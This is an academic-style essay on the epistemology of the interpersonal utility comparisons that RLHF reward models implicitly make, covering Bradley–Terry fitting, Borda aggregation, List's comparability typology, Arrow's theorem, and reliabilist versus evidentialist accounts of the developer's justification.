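# Justifying aggregated human value judgements in AI training data: reliability or evidence

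## How value judgements become training data, and what could justify relying on them

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's opinions of what the chatbots write. An annotator, often a paid worker, reads two answers to the same request and picks one. The developer collects choices from many annotators, fits a statistical model to all the choices, and adjusts the chatbot to produce more of the kind of answer people picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

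The annotators do not all pick the same answer, but the statistical model has to rank the answers in one order. Suppose answer A suits some people and answer B suits others. A developer who trains the chatbot towards A, and thinks this is better for everybody taken together, is committed to the claim that those who gain from A gain more than the others lose. Economists and philosophers call this an interpersonal comparison, meaning a claim that compares one person's utility level, gain or loss with another's. Utility is, roughly, how well things go for someone.

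Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, offers two well-known kinds of account of what would justify a developer in believing such a claim. Reliabilists judge a belief by how often the process that formed it gets things right, while evidentialists judge it by the evidence the believer has. The two agree about most everyday beliefs but may disagree about comparisons between people.

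### One label, from the choice to the chatbot

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. The goldfish in one poem dreams of life beyond her bowl, while the other looks forward to fresh flakes and perhaps a castle. A hypothetical annotator, Ana, sees both poems and picks the first.

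Ana's choice becomes one row in a table, containing the request, the poem she picked and the poem she passed over. By this stage the chatbot has already trained on model answers that people wrote. But Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that qualities such as tone or creativity seldom come down to one correct answer that someone could write out. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so Ana is asked to compare. The row doesn't record why she chose that poem or, in the standard format, how strongly she preferred it.

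The developer then pools this row with those from other annotators. If several annotators have compared the same pair, the developer may first reduce their choices to a single verdict by majority vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how RLHF combines conflicting opinions, reports that many prominent projects do this and discard the split as noise. The developer uses the pooled rows to train a reward model, which gives each output a single score. Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs the score.

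The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), it sets

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B). If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being chosen. If A leads by one point, its chance is about 73 per cent, and if it leads by two, about 88 per cent.

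Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up and the other answer's score down. The push is proportional to the probability the model currently gives the opposite choice, so an unexpected label moves the scores further than an expected one. If ten annotators compare the goldfish poems, seven prefer the one Ana picked and nothing else affects the two scores, the pushes balance when the model gives that choice a probability of 70 per cent. At that point, the score of Ana's pick is higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

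Only the difference between two scores has meaning. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes for the whole family of such models. A score of 3 therefore does not measure how satisfied anyone is.

In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier chatbot. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal outcome as a formula in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the score and β measures how strongly the developer favours high scores. In the goldfish case, if the old chatbot was equally likely to write either poem, β = 1 gives a 70 to 30 split between them, the same as among the annotators. At β = 5,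 the favoured poem comes up nearly 99 times in 100, even though three in ten annotators preferred the other.

### What one score for many people assumes

Read literally, the formula treats annotators as interchangeable. Each answer has one true quality, every annotator perceives it with the same amount of random error, and any disagreement between two annotators comes from that error. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explicitly assumes that all annotators are identical and that the noise is the same throughout. This does little harm on questions where people mostly agree. But Halpern and colleagues point out that the method handles a conflict of values in exactly the same way as a lapse of attention.

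Statisticians have built variants that let annotators differ. One gives each annotator a factor γ and makes the probability of a choice depend on γ times the difference in scores. An annotator with a high γ follows the scores closely, while one with a γ near zero chooses almost at random, so the fit discounts that person's labels. This is an improvement when the discounted annotators are careless. It may be worse than the plain version when they have different preferences, because the model still has only one set of scores for everyone, and a person with steady but unusual tastes can get a low γ, just as a careless one would.

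Real choices can also fail to fit the formula. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways this happens. A person may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A, because a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores fits that cycle. Or annotators may differ in what they want. The paper reports a result by Qin and colleagues that, in this second case, a developer cannot identify the types of annotator in the pool from choices between pairs, and would need rankings of three or more answers.

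Halpern and colleagues work out exactly what the fit produces when people disagree, in an idealised case with unlimited data and a score that can take any value for each answer. The reward model then ranks the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the number of alternatives it beats in each annotator's ranking, added up over all annotators. Suppose there are five annotators and three answers, which the developer pairs up equally often. Three annotators rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats two alternatives in three rankings and none in the other two, so it scores six. Answer B beats one alternative in three rankings and two in the other two, so it scores seven. The reward model ranks B first, although three of the five annotators prefer A to B.

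If the developer had taken majority votes before fitting, A would have come first, since it wins both of its contests by three votes to two. That step would change the winner, even though it looks like data cleaning. Each ranking is the correct output of a voting rule, not a statistical error, and the developer chose the rule, perhaps without noticing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a system trained on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors optimises an implicit aggregation rule and should not be taken to represent society's preferences.

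### Labels from people, models and written principles

In current practice, human choices are only one source of labels. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model ranks the answers, which costs much less than paying people. Constitutional AI also gives the model a written list of principles, chosen by people, to apply as it ranks. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a new version of its list in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the list is used directly to make training data and rank responses. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of artificial training data, including rankings of possible responses, and that this data can be used to train later versions of Claude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its published report on that model, still has a section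 on crowd workers next to the one on training data.

It is hard to see how using a model to label in place of people would spare the developer from weighing one person's loss against another's. A principle that asks for consideration towards everyone affected doesn't settle whose loss counts for more when an answer suits some people and hurts others. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosopher's study of what annotators are for, Coyne (2026) observes that a model applying such a principle draws on its training text, which may supply independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture. The model's weighting of different people's losses comes from somewhere in that material, and tracing it is harder than asking ten annotators how they weigh those losses.

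### Which poem is nicer, and which answer is dangerous

A label can be read as a report of what the annotator prefers (the preference reading) or as the annotator's opinion on a question whose answer does not depend on him or her (the judgement reading). Whoever pools the labels must meet very different requirements under each reading.

Ana prefers the first goldfish poem, and another annotator, Ben, prefers the second. On the preference reading, neither is mistaken. The first poem is better for the two of them overall only if Ana gains more from getting it instead of the second than Ben loses. To establish that, the developer needs a common unit for her gain and his loss, or at least a rate of exchange between them. The labels show that both are above zero but not which is larger.

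Suppose a user asks how to get a bathroom clean, and one of two answers recommends mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which gives off a toxic gas. Ana marks that answer as the one with a dangerous error, and Ben marks the other. On the judgement reading, one of them is wrong, and their preferences don't affect which. If Ana is a chemist and Ben is guessing, the developer needs to weight their judgements by how likely each is to be right. Giving Ana's judgement more weight doesn't make her interests more important, and no one's loss has to be offset by someone else's gain.

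The two kinds of label are recorded in the same way. Liu and colleagues take a running example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. A user asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. The dataset records this choice as a preference, though it is most naturally read as an opinion about a fact.

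Many labels fall between the goldfish and bleach examples. Ana might pick a poem because she thinks children would enjoy it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates the preferences a technique happens to elicit from all-things-considered preferences, which also include social and moral considerations. A label that expresses the second kind already takes other people's interests into account. The case is harder when a developer asks annotators which answer is better for everyone it affects. Their replies are judgements, so the developer can pool them without weighing Ana's interests against Ben's. But each annotator now has to decide how much one person's gain should count against another's loss, and may be no better placed to do so than the developer.

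Coyne reviewed the best-known RLHF papers to see whether developers tell annotators which kind of answer they want, and found three roles for annotators, which are seldom named and often mixed. In the first, annotators extend the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time for. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper is an example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. In the second role, annotators supply evidence, either about some fact or about what the community believes or prefers. In 2022 papers, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and hoped for some wisdom of the crowd, while DeepMind asked annotators whether answers broke particular rules. In the third role, annotators have authority, like a small legislature,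 and the developer has reason to follow their decision because of who they are.

OpenAI instructed annotators that outputs should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Annotators cannot tell from this whether to give the company's view, the public's or their own, and Coyne expects the labels to mix all three. A developer with such a dataset cannot dismiss the problem of weights simply by declaring that the labels are judgements.

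### The developer's belief

Ana is clearly justified in her belief about which poem she likes. The developer needs to justify a different belief, that output A is better overall than output B for the people concerned. Suppose A is a blunt reply to someone who asks about a frightening diagnosis, and B is a gentle one. Most annotators find the blunt reply slightly more useful, but a few find it crushing. A developer who trains towards bluntness because the majority prefers it, and who thinks this leaves users as a whole better off, believes that the majority's small gains outweigh the minority's large losses.

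A developer could avoid holding any such belief. One who treats annotators as stand-ins for the company need only say that the chatbot behaves as the company wishes. One who grants annotators authority can say that a fair body of people decided, and that its decision gives reason to act without showing that anything is true. Coyne thinks this implausible for a lone annotator. Such authority requires a random or representative selection of the population, and probably the developer's consent to be bound as well. Both positions are coherent, but a developer who adopts either can no longer tell the public, on the basis of the labels, that the system is better for people overall.

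It may also be that nobody at the company has ever put the thought into words. The philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguishes *ex post* justification, which applies to a belief someone holds, from *ex ante* justification, which applies to a belief someone does not yet hold but could justifiably form from their present state of mind. Where the developer does not yet hold the belief, we can ask whether it is justified *ex ante*.

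### Reliabilism and evidentialism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) gave reliabilism its classic statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes his theory, process reliabilism, as the first reliabilist approach to justification and the most widely discussed. Goldman starts from ways of forming beliefs that everyone agrees are bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation. These all produce error a large part of the time, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce truth. He concludes that the justification of a belief depends on the process that caused it, and that a process confers justification when it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

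Goldman uses "process" to mean a general kind of operation that turns inputs into outputs. It has to be a general kind because a single operation is either right or wrong, and cannot be right, say, 80 per cent of the time. He does not require a process to be perfect, and he sets no threshold for how reliable it must be. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn (2020), in *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism*, describe the measure of reliability as the proportion of true beliefs among those the process directly produces, leaving aside any later good or bad effects of those beliefs.

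Even good reasoning will often reach false conclusions from false premises. For processes that start from earlier beliefs, Goldman therefore asks for conditional reliability, meaning that enough of the outputs must be true when the inputs are true. The inputs must also be justified. This matters for a developer who reasons from beliefs about the annotators to a conclusion about what is better overall, because the premise about what the labels mean may be unjustified even if the statistics are impeccable.

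Reliabilism must also account for defeaters, which are reasons to give up a belief. In Goldman's example, Jones remembers being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that his memories of it are spurious. Jones ignores them and goes on believing his memories, which are in fact accurate. Goldman holds that Jones is not justified, because he could have used another reliable process, taking account of what his parents said, and it would have led him to drop the belief. Roughly, Goldman's amended principle is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process and the believer has no other reliable process available that would have removed it.

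Goldman explicitly says that the principle does not require believers to know that the process behind their belief is reliable. Someone who has long forgotten the evidence for a belief may be unable to defend it, yet the belief may have kept its justification through memory.

Goldman's theory does not carry over directly to a labelling pipeline. In the 1979 paper he counts only operations inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process, "though with some hesitation", and a reward model is outside the developer's. The simplest repair is to take the process to be the developer's practice of believing what the pipeline's rankings indicate. Another is to assess the pipeline directly as a social practice. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn note that Goldman, in his later work on social epistemology, judges such practices by how far they raise the level of true belief in a community. The first repair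 keeps closer to the question about the developer, because assessing a practice does not by itself settle whether one person's belief is justified.

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) argue that an attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement) is justified for a person at a time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. They reject the idea that justification depends on a belief's causes. Someone who looks at a green lawn in broad daylight is justified in believing that there is something green ahead. Someone who wonders whether the number of ducks in existence is even should suspend judgement, because the evidence favours neither answer. On this view, a developer whose evidence equally supports "A is better for people overall" and "B is better for people overall" should also suspend judgement.

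Feldman and Conee grant that the cause of a belief matters to a different kind of merit, which they call being well-founded. A well-founded belief fits the evidence and is based on it. Suppose Alfred has good evidence for a statement but believes it only because he likes the sound of the sentence. On their view, his belief is justified but not well-founded. Similarly, a developer might have good evidence that a reply is better for users but believe it only because it suits the company.

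They also distinguish justified belief from what it would be moral or prudent to believe. Similarly, a company that has to release its chatbot with some setting may have decent practical reasons for choosing one while it suspends judgement on who gains more. Those reasons would support the choice, but not the claim that it is better for people overall.

### The case that divides them

Suppose a developer's pipeline produces comparisons between people's gains and losses. Suppose also that each comparison is either true or false and that nearly all are true, but that no evidence available to the developer supports them. Is the developer justified in relying on them, that is, in believing them and training the system accordingly?

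The case requires a developer who has no reason to trust the pipeline and no particular reason to distrust it. Evidence that the pipeline works is also evidence for its outputs. If the developer had tested it on comparisons with known answers and seen it get 95 out of 100 right, they could cite that record for the next comparison, and an evidentialist could be satisfied. The case must therefore exclude such a track record as well as direct evidence about the people. It must also exclude strong signs that the pipeline fails, since the developer would then be like Jones and the reliabilist would withdraw approval too.

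On Goldman's 1979 account, extended to pipelines as described, the answer is yes, because the process is reliable and nothing defeats it. The developer does not need to know that it is reliable. On Feldman and Conee's account the answer is no, and the justified attitude is to suspend judgement. They say the same about a clairvoyant imagined by the philosopher Laurence BonJour, who is accurate about the President's whereabouts but has no evidence of his ability. The accounts differ on whether a reliable process is enough to justify a belief when the believer has no evidence. A second developer with the same labels and confidence, but a pipeline that gets most comparisons wrong, could not tell the difference.

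## What a comparison between people claims, and why labels do not settle it

A developer who thinks the blunt reply leaves users better off as a whole is claiming that the total gains are larger than the total losses. Another developer might care more about who ends up worst off, and would need a different claim. What counts as evidence depends on which claim the developer is making.

The philosopher Christian List distinguishes three kinds of comparison in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002). He uses "utility" to mean a form of welfare that only the person who has it can experience, and that may show in that person's choices or other outward signs.

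### Levels, gains and a shared zero

Write u_i(x) for the utility of person i in outcome x. A comparison of levels relates how well off two people are:

u_i(x) ≥ u_j(y)

A comparison between people claims that person i is at least as well off in outcome x as person j is in outcome y. For instance, someone might say that a frightened patient who gets the blunt reply is better off than a lonely patient who gets the gentle reply.

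A comparison of units relates gains and losses:

(u_i(x₁) − u_i(y₁)) / (u_j(x₂) − u_j(y₂)) = λ

If λ is 20, person i's gain from moving from y₁ to x₁ is 20 times person j's gain from moving from y₂ to x₂. If λ is negative, one person gains while the other loses.

The last kind places a person above, at or below a zero that means the same for everybody:

sign(u_i(x)) = δ, where δ is 1, 0 or −1

The zero might mark the line between pleasure and pain. The formula mentions only one person, but it allows comparisons between people, since someone above the line is better off than someone below it.

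A developer needs levels to protect whoever is worst off and units to add up gains and losses. Knowing the levels does not give the developer the units, because a user who is better off than another whatever the chatbot writes may also have more to lose from a bad answer.

### Which claims survive a change of scale

Utility has no natural scale, so some statements about utility numbers reflect only the choice of scale, as with temperature. In Celsius, 20 degrees is twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, so "twice as hot" depends on the scale. However, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 20 to 25 in Fahrenheit too, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

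List applies the same test to comparisons between people. If two sets of utility numbers fit the evidence equally well, they carry the same information. A comparison is meaningful only if it gives the same result on every set of numbers that fits the evidence equally well.

Suppose a developer assigns Ann a utility of 3 in outcome x and 2 in outcome y, and assigns Ben 1 in x and 3 in y. On these numbers, Ann gains 1 if x happens rather than y, and Ben gains 2 if y happens rather than x. Whether these differences mean anything depends on how the developer got the numbers.

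If the developer knows only how each person ranks the outcomes, the utilities are ordinal. The developer can use any numbers that keep each person's ranking, and can change one person's numbers without changing the other's. Ann's 3 and 2 can become 30 and 2, which makes her gain 28 and reverses the result. Adding 100 to both of Ben's numbers puts him above Ann in either outcome. Whichever numbers the developer chooses, the only claims that always hold are that Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y.

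Choices between gambles reveal more. Suppose a third outcome, z, has utility 0 for Ann, and she is indifferent between getting y for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of x and a one-third chance of z. If she satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for such choices, y lies two-thirds of the way from z to x on her utility scale. Her utilities are now cardinal, meaning that the relative sizes of her own gains are fixed. The developer can still replace each number u with a + bu, for any a and any positive b, just as one can change from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

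But Ann and Ben each have their own a and b. If the developer multiplies Ann's numbers by ten, y is still two-thirds of the way from z to x, so the new numbers fit all her choices. Her gain from x is now 10, while Ben's gain from y is still 2. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, makes the related point that if a sum of such utilities ranks outcomes correctly, it will generally stop doing so when someone picks different, equally valid numbers for each person. She also discusses Amartya Sen and John Weymark's earlier doubts about whether utilities that come from gambles measure well-being at all. She tentatively thinks that the word "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity before decision theory. If so, we have to decide what to measure even to say how much better x is for Ann.

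Utilities are unit-comparable when everyone must have the same b. Ann then gains b and Ben gains 2b, so his gain is twice hers on every permitted scale. Each person still has a separate a, so we can't infer which of them is better off. The table gives List's results for these cases and several others.

| What the developer can fix | Rescaling that remains open | Levels comparable? | Gains and losses comparable? | Side of zero comparable? |
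|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | A separate increasing function for each person | No | No | No |
| Each person's ranking, and a shared zero | Separate increasing functions that keep every sign | No | No | Yes |
| Relative sizes of each person's own gains | aᵢ + bᵢu | No | No | No |
| The same, with a shared unit | aᵢ + bu | No | Yes | No |
| Rankings, with shared levels | One increasing function for everyone | Yes | No | No |
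| Relative gains, with shared units and levels | a + bu for everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with a shared zero | bu for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Jevons, Robbins and Arrow

Many economists have doubted that any evidence could move a developer down this table to a row that allows comparison. William Stanley Jevons (1879) gave an early statement of this doubt in *The Theory of Political Economy*. He wanted to make economics mathematical, and he thought it could use quantities of pleasure without a unit of pleasure, because each person weighs their own pleasures. Someone who has bought enough of a good would get as much pleasure from a little more of it as from the money it costs. Jevons compared the will to a pendulum, whose swings let physicists measure gravity although they cannot observe gravity itself.

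He saw no way of doing this between two minds. One mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, and nobody could discover the difference if it held "in a like ratio in all directions". If Ben felt everything a thousand times as strongly as Ann but was otherwise just like her, he would make exactly the same trade-offs as she does. His choices would reveal the difference if he were a thousand times as sensitive to rudeness alone, because he would then give up a great deal of money, time and comfort to avoid a rude answer.

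Jevons thought economics did not need to compare feelings between people, because he held that people weigh their motives only against other motives of their own. A developer who claims that a chatbot is better for people overall cannot use this argument to avoid such comparisons.

In a 1932 passage that List quotes, Lionel Robbins rejected introspection as a way to compare people, because looking into your own mind does not measure what is going on in someone else's. His position may have been milder than that of the uncompromising sceptic he is often taken to be. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his differences with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". An article on Mises Wire, a site associated with a school of economists who would ban interpersonal comparisons from welfare economics, points out that the comment does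 not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless.

Kenneth Arrow went further, writing in 1951, in a passage that List quotes, that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". A year earlier, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, he had assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare economics, so that a ranking describes a person's tastes completely. Jevons's argument allows that Ben may really be more susceptible than Ann even if nobody can detect it, whereas on Arrow's view there seems to be no such difference to detect.

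### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

List distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. Evidence determines a claim if it implies the claim. It leaves a claim underdetermined if it is consistent with the claim but does not imply it, so that some incompatible claim also fits the evidence. The matter is indeterminate if, in addition, no further fact makes any of the rival claims true.

Nobody's evidence determines whether the number of ducks in existence is even, but there is a fact about it. List illustrates indeterminacy, where there is no such fact, with the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", or "undetached rabbit part" if the linguist adjusts the translation of other sentences to match. Quine held that everything the speakers say or do would fit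 rival translations, and that there is no further fact about which is right. In physics, by contrast, he thought that the evidence leaves theories underdetermined but that one of them may still be true.

Which of the two applies to utility matters to a reliabilist, because a procedure cannot tend to produce true comparisons if no comparison is true. List's main argument needs only the weaker claim. He imagines having far better evidence than anyone ever will: first every person's complete ranking of all the outcomes, then also their every choice between gambles, and finally observable signs of utility such as facial expressions, heartbeat, brain activity and what people say about how they feel. If all this evidence cannot solve a problem, ordinary evidence cannot solve it either.

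Rankings and gambles leave the developer in the ordinal and cardinal rows of the table, which don't allow comparisons between people. Outward signs such as heart rate allow us to compare Ann's utility with Ben's only if utility affects both their bodies in the same way. Suppose somebody multiplies all Ben's utilities by ten and also says that each unit of his utility produces a tenth of the outward effect. Every observation stays the same. Assuming that utility shows itself alike in everyone would rule this out. List thinks there can be good non-empirical reasons for adopting that assumption, or for fixing a common scale by stipulation, but he doesn't claim that the observations establish it.

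His definition of "determined" is very demanding, since evidence rarely implies an interesting theory. A detective's evidence, for example, can strongly support the conclusion that a suspect is guilty without implying it. An evidentialist cares whether the evidence favours one rival over the other, and so need not suspend judgement about a comparison just because it is underdetermined.

People compare each other's utilities every day, apparently without much trouble. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in which two children must share one can of soup. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to clam chowder. They agree on the chowder, and most parents would say they got it right. Rossi replies that the children's agreement shows that they believe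 their preferences to be comparable in strength, which they could believe even if there were no fact of the matter.

### Ann and Ben

A label is much thinner evidence than the faces of two children looking at soup. To apply the Bradley–Terry model to people who want different things, give each annotator i separate utilities and a factor k(i), like the earlier γ, for how closely that annotator's choices follow them:

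log-odds that i chooses x over y = k(i) × (u_i(x) − u_i(y))

Two annotators with the same stake in an answer can have very different log-odds if one of them is more careful.

Suppose the developer asks Ann and Ben to compare x and y many times, on occasions far enough apart that they don't just repeat their last choice. Ann chooses x 73 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 1 in favour of x. Ben chooses y 88 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of 2 in favour of y. This is better data than a developer normally has, because an annotator usually sees a given pair only once.

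If k is 1 for both, Ann gains 1 from x and Ben gains 2 from y, so y is better for the two of them by 1. Now suppose Ben is four times as consistent as Ann, so his k is 4. His log-odds of 2 then come from a utility difference of only 0.5, which is smaller than Ann's gain of 1, so x is better by 0.5. In general, y is better if Ben's k is less than twice Ann's, and x is better if it is more than twice.

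The choices reveal only the product of k and the utility difference. Ben might care a lot and choose somewhat carelessly, or care little and choose very carefully. If the developer divides all Ben's utilities by four and multiplies his k by four, every possible record of his choices keeps the same probability. This is stronger than underdetermination in List's sense, because the choices don't favour either hypothesis over the other. Any support for a view about k has to come from elsewhere. A million more labels would measure the two products more precisely but would not help to separate their factors.

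Jevons's example of the susceptible mind has the same structure. We cannot tell from Ben's choices on other questions whether he feels everything four times as strongly as Ann or is four times as consistent, because either would give him sharper preferences on every question.

Statisticians can estimate γ because their variant of the model gives all annotators the same scores, so any difference in their log-odds for x over y must come from how closely they follow those scores. If Ann and Ben have separate utilities, the difference could also come from how much better each thinks x is than y.

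The usual reward model does not include a separate k for each annotator. If Ann and Ben supply equally many labels, x wins 42.5 per cent of the pooled comparisons, the average of Ann's 73 per cent and Ben's 12 per cent. The fitted model therefore scores y about 0.3 higher than x. It does so without any evidence about k, and would give the same result even if Ben's k were four times Ann's and x were the better answer for the two of them together.

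The pooled data average people's probabilities, so even if k is equal for everybody, the fit can rank options differently from a sum of utilities. Suppose two annotators like Ann each have log-odds of 1 for x, and a third has log-odds of 3 for y. With k equal to 1 for everybody, y is better overall, because the gain from y is 3 and the combined gain from x is 2. But x wins about 50.3 per cent of the pooled comparisons, so the fit ranks it first. This happens because a probability cannot rise above 100 per cent, however much somebody cares.

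A developer can solve this second problem by fitting a separate reward function for each annotator and then combining the functions. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes methods of this kind, including a utilitarian one and one called leximin, which gives priority to the worst-off person and then to the next worst-off. The paper's model lets rewards differ between people but uses the same function to convert everyone's reward differences into choice probabilities, which means that everyone has the same k. With Ann and Ben, adding the rewards would put y ahead by 1.

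This is still an improvement on the pooled fit, because it no longer treats a conflict of values as noise. But the comparison now depends on k being equal across people, and the choices give no evidence for that. Leximin also needs to compare levels of reward between people. Choices do not reveal these levels either, because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards leaves that person's choices unchanged.

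### Response times, ratings and payments

A developer might also record how quickly people choose. List mentions a proposal by Waldner to use the spontaneity of choices, assuming that a quicker choice indicates a larger gain. If Ben picks y in one second and Ann takes four to pick x, he may have more at stake, or he may just read faster. The developer could correct for reading speed by comparing Ben's time on this pair with his usual time, but that would also remove any general difference in how strongly he feels, which is what the developer wanted to find out. Response times may help to tell a cautious annotator from a hasty one, and so suggest which values of k are plausible, but they don't establish how much a second's hesitation indicates about Ann's utility compared with Ben's.

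The developer could instead ask Ann and Ben how much better their favoured answer is, but words such as "slightly" and "much" may mean different things to them. Numerical ratings do not settle the comparison either, even if the developer rescales them so that each person's worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Rossi considers two people who both score an option at 0.5 on such a scale. Each places it halfway between their own worst and best outcomes, but one person's preference for the best option could still be ten times as intense as the other's.

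Ratings also give annotators a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues point out that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to pull the overall rating towards their own view. Ben could do the same once he learns that large numbers count for more. Park and colleagues develop a mechanism that makes honest reporting in the annotator's own interest, for feedback in which annotators state probabilities. Honest reporting solves the problem of exaggeration, but it still gives Ben no way to check his unit against Ann's.

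Unlike the other measures, payments share a unit, but a pound may be worth more to one person than to another. Suppose Ann would pay at most £2 to get x instead of y, and Ben would pay at most £3 to get y instead of x. By Jevons's reasoning about purchases, Ann's gain from x is about as large as the gain she would get from spending the £2 on something else, and Ben's gain from y is about as large as the gain he would get from spending the £3 on something else. To compare the two gains, the developer needs to know what a pound is worth to each of them. If it is worth twice as much to Ann, who may be poorer, her £2 outweighs his £3. The developer therefore still faces an unknown ratio, now between their values of money instead of their values of k.

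All these measures together would still be useful. If Ben chose slowly, called the difference slight, offered ten pence and looked bored, most people would conclude that he didn't much mind, and they would probably be right. Anyone who claimed that he minded enormously would have to suppose that every one of these measures understates his feelings. But Rossi agrees with List that more behavioural evidence of this sort settles the matter only when combined with a non-empirical principle, for instance that people who are alike in all observable respects have the same utilities. Response times, ratings and payments can make some comparisons seem implausible, but they cannot break the tie between Ann and Ben unless the developer first assumes that at least one of these measures means the same for both.

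### Arrow's theorem

A developer could avoid comparing people by using only their rankings. Majority voting does this, since it counts people without measuring how much they care, but it can fail to produce an overall ranking. Arrow's 1950 paper opens with an example in which three voters must choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers cold war to hot war and hot war to disarmament, and the third prefers hot war to disarmament and disarmament to cold war. Majorities therefore prefer disarmament to cold war, cold war to hot war, and hot war to disarmament, which forms a cycle.

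Arrow proved that no other method avoids all such difficulties. His theorem concerns four conditions on rules that combine each person's ranking of three or more options into one collective ranking.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Weak Pareto principle: if everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.
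- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule that uses only individual rankings satisfies all four.

A reward model gives each output a single number, so it always produces a ranking and must break one of the other conditions. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analysed, it ranks outputs by Borda score and breaks independence. In the earlier example of five annotators, B came first by seven points to six. If the developer drops C, A wins by three to two, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. So whether B is "better overall" than A depends on whether the chatbot also happened to write C.

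Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the difficulty comes from having too little information. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes how Sen replaced rankings with utility numbers and then asked which rules become possible as more of the information in those numbers becomes meaningful. Knowing the relative sizes of each person's own gains does not help. An allowed change of scale can turn Ann's cardinal utilities of 3 for x and 2 for y into 100 and 0, so from these two outcomes alone the developer can learn only that she prefers x. To learn more, the developer would have to measure the gap against a third outcome, which independence forbids.

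Comparisons between people make some acceptable rules possible. Roberts reports a result of Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that if only gains and losses are comparable, the rules meeting Arrow's conditions are those that add up utilities with some weight for each person. If the rule must also treat people alike, the weights are equal and the rule is utilitarian. If only levels are comparable, a rule that treats people alike and never gives a worse-off person less weight than a better-off one must be maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. List adds that a shared zero is also enough for some acceptable rule to exist, even without comparable levels or gains.

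These rules can disagree. Suppose that Ann's utilities really are 3 in x and 2 in y, and that Ben's are 1 in x and 1.5 in y. The total is 4 for x and 3.5 for y, so the utilitarian rule chooses x. Ben is worse off than Ann in both outcomes and does better in y, so maximin chooses y. A developer who had solved the problem of k would still have to choose between the rules, and could not do so by measuring Ann's and Ben's gains.

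Roberts also warns that comparable levels and units together allow less than they seem to. Suppose a rule ranks utilities of 10 and 10 for two people as equal to 8 and 14. Without a shared zero, the developer can double all the differences from 10, so the rule must also rank 10 and 10 as equal to 6 and 18. The rule cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, though many people would want it to.

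The theorem gives a developer a strong motive to compare people's utilities, but no evidence for any particular comparison. With Ann and Ben, the utilitarian rule can rank x and y only after someone supplies the ratio of their values of k. A developer who sets the ratio to 1 because the rule requires a number has no more evidence for y than before.

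## Whether imagining another person's position is a reliable way to compare

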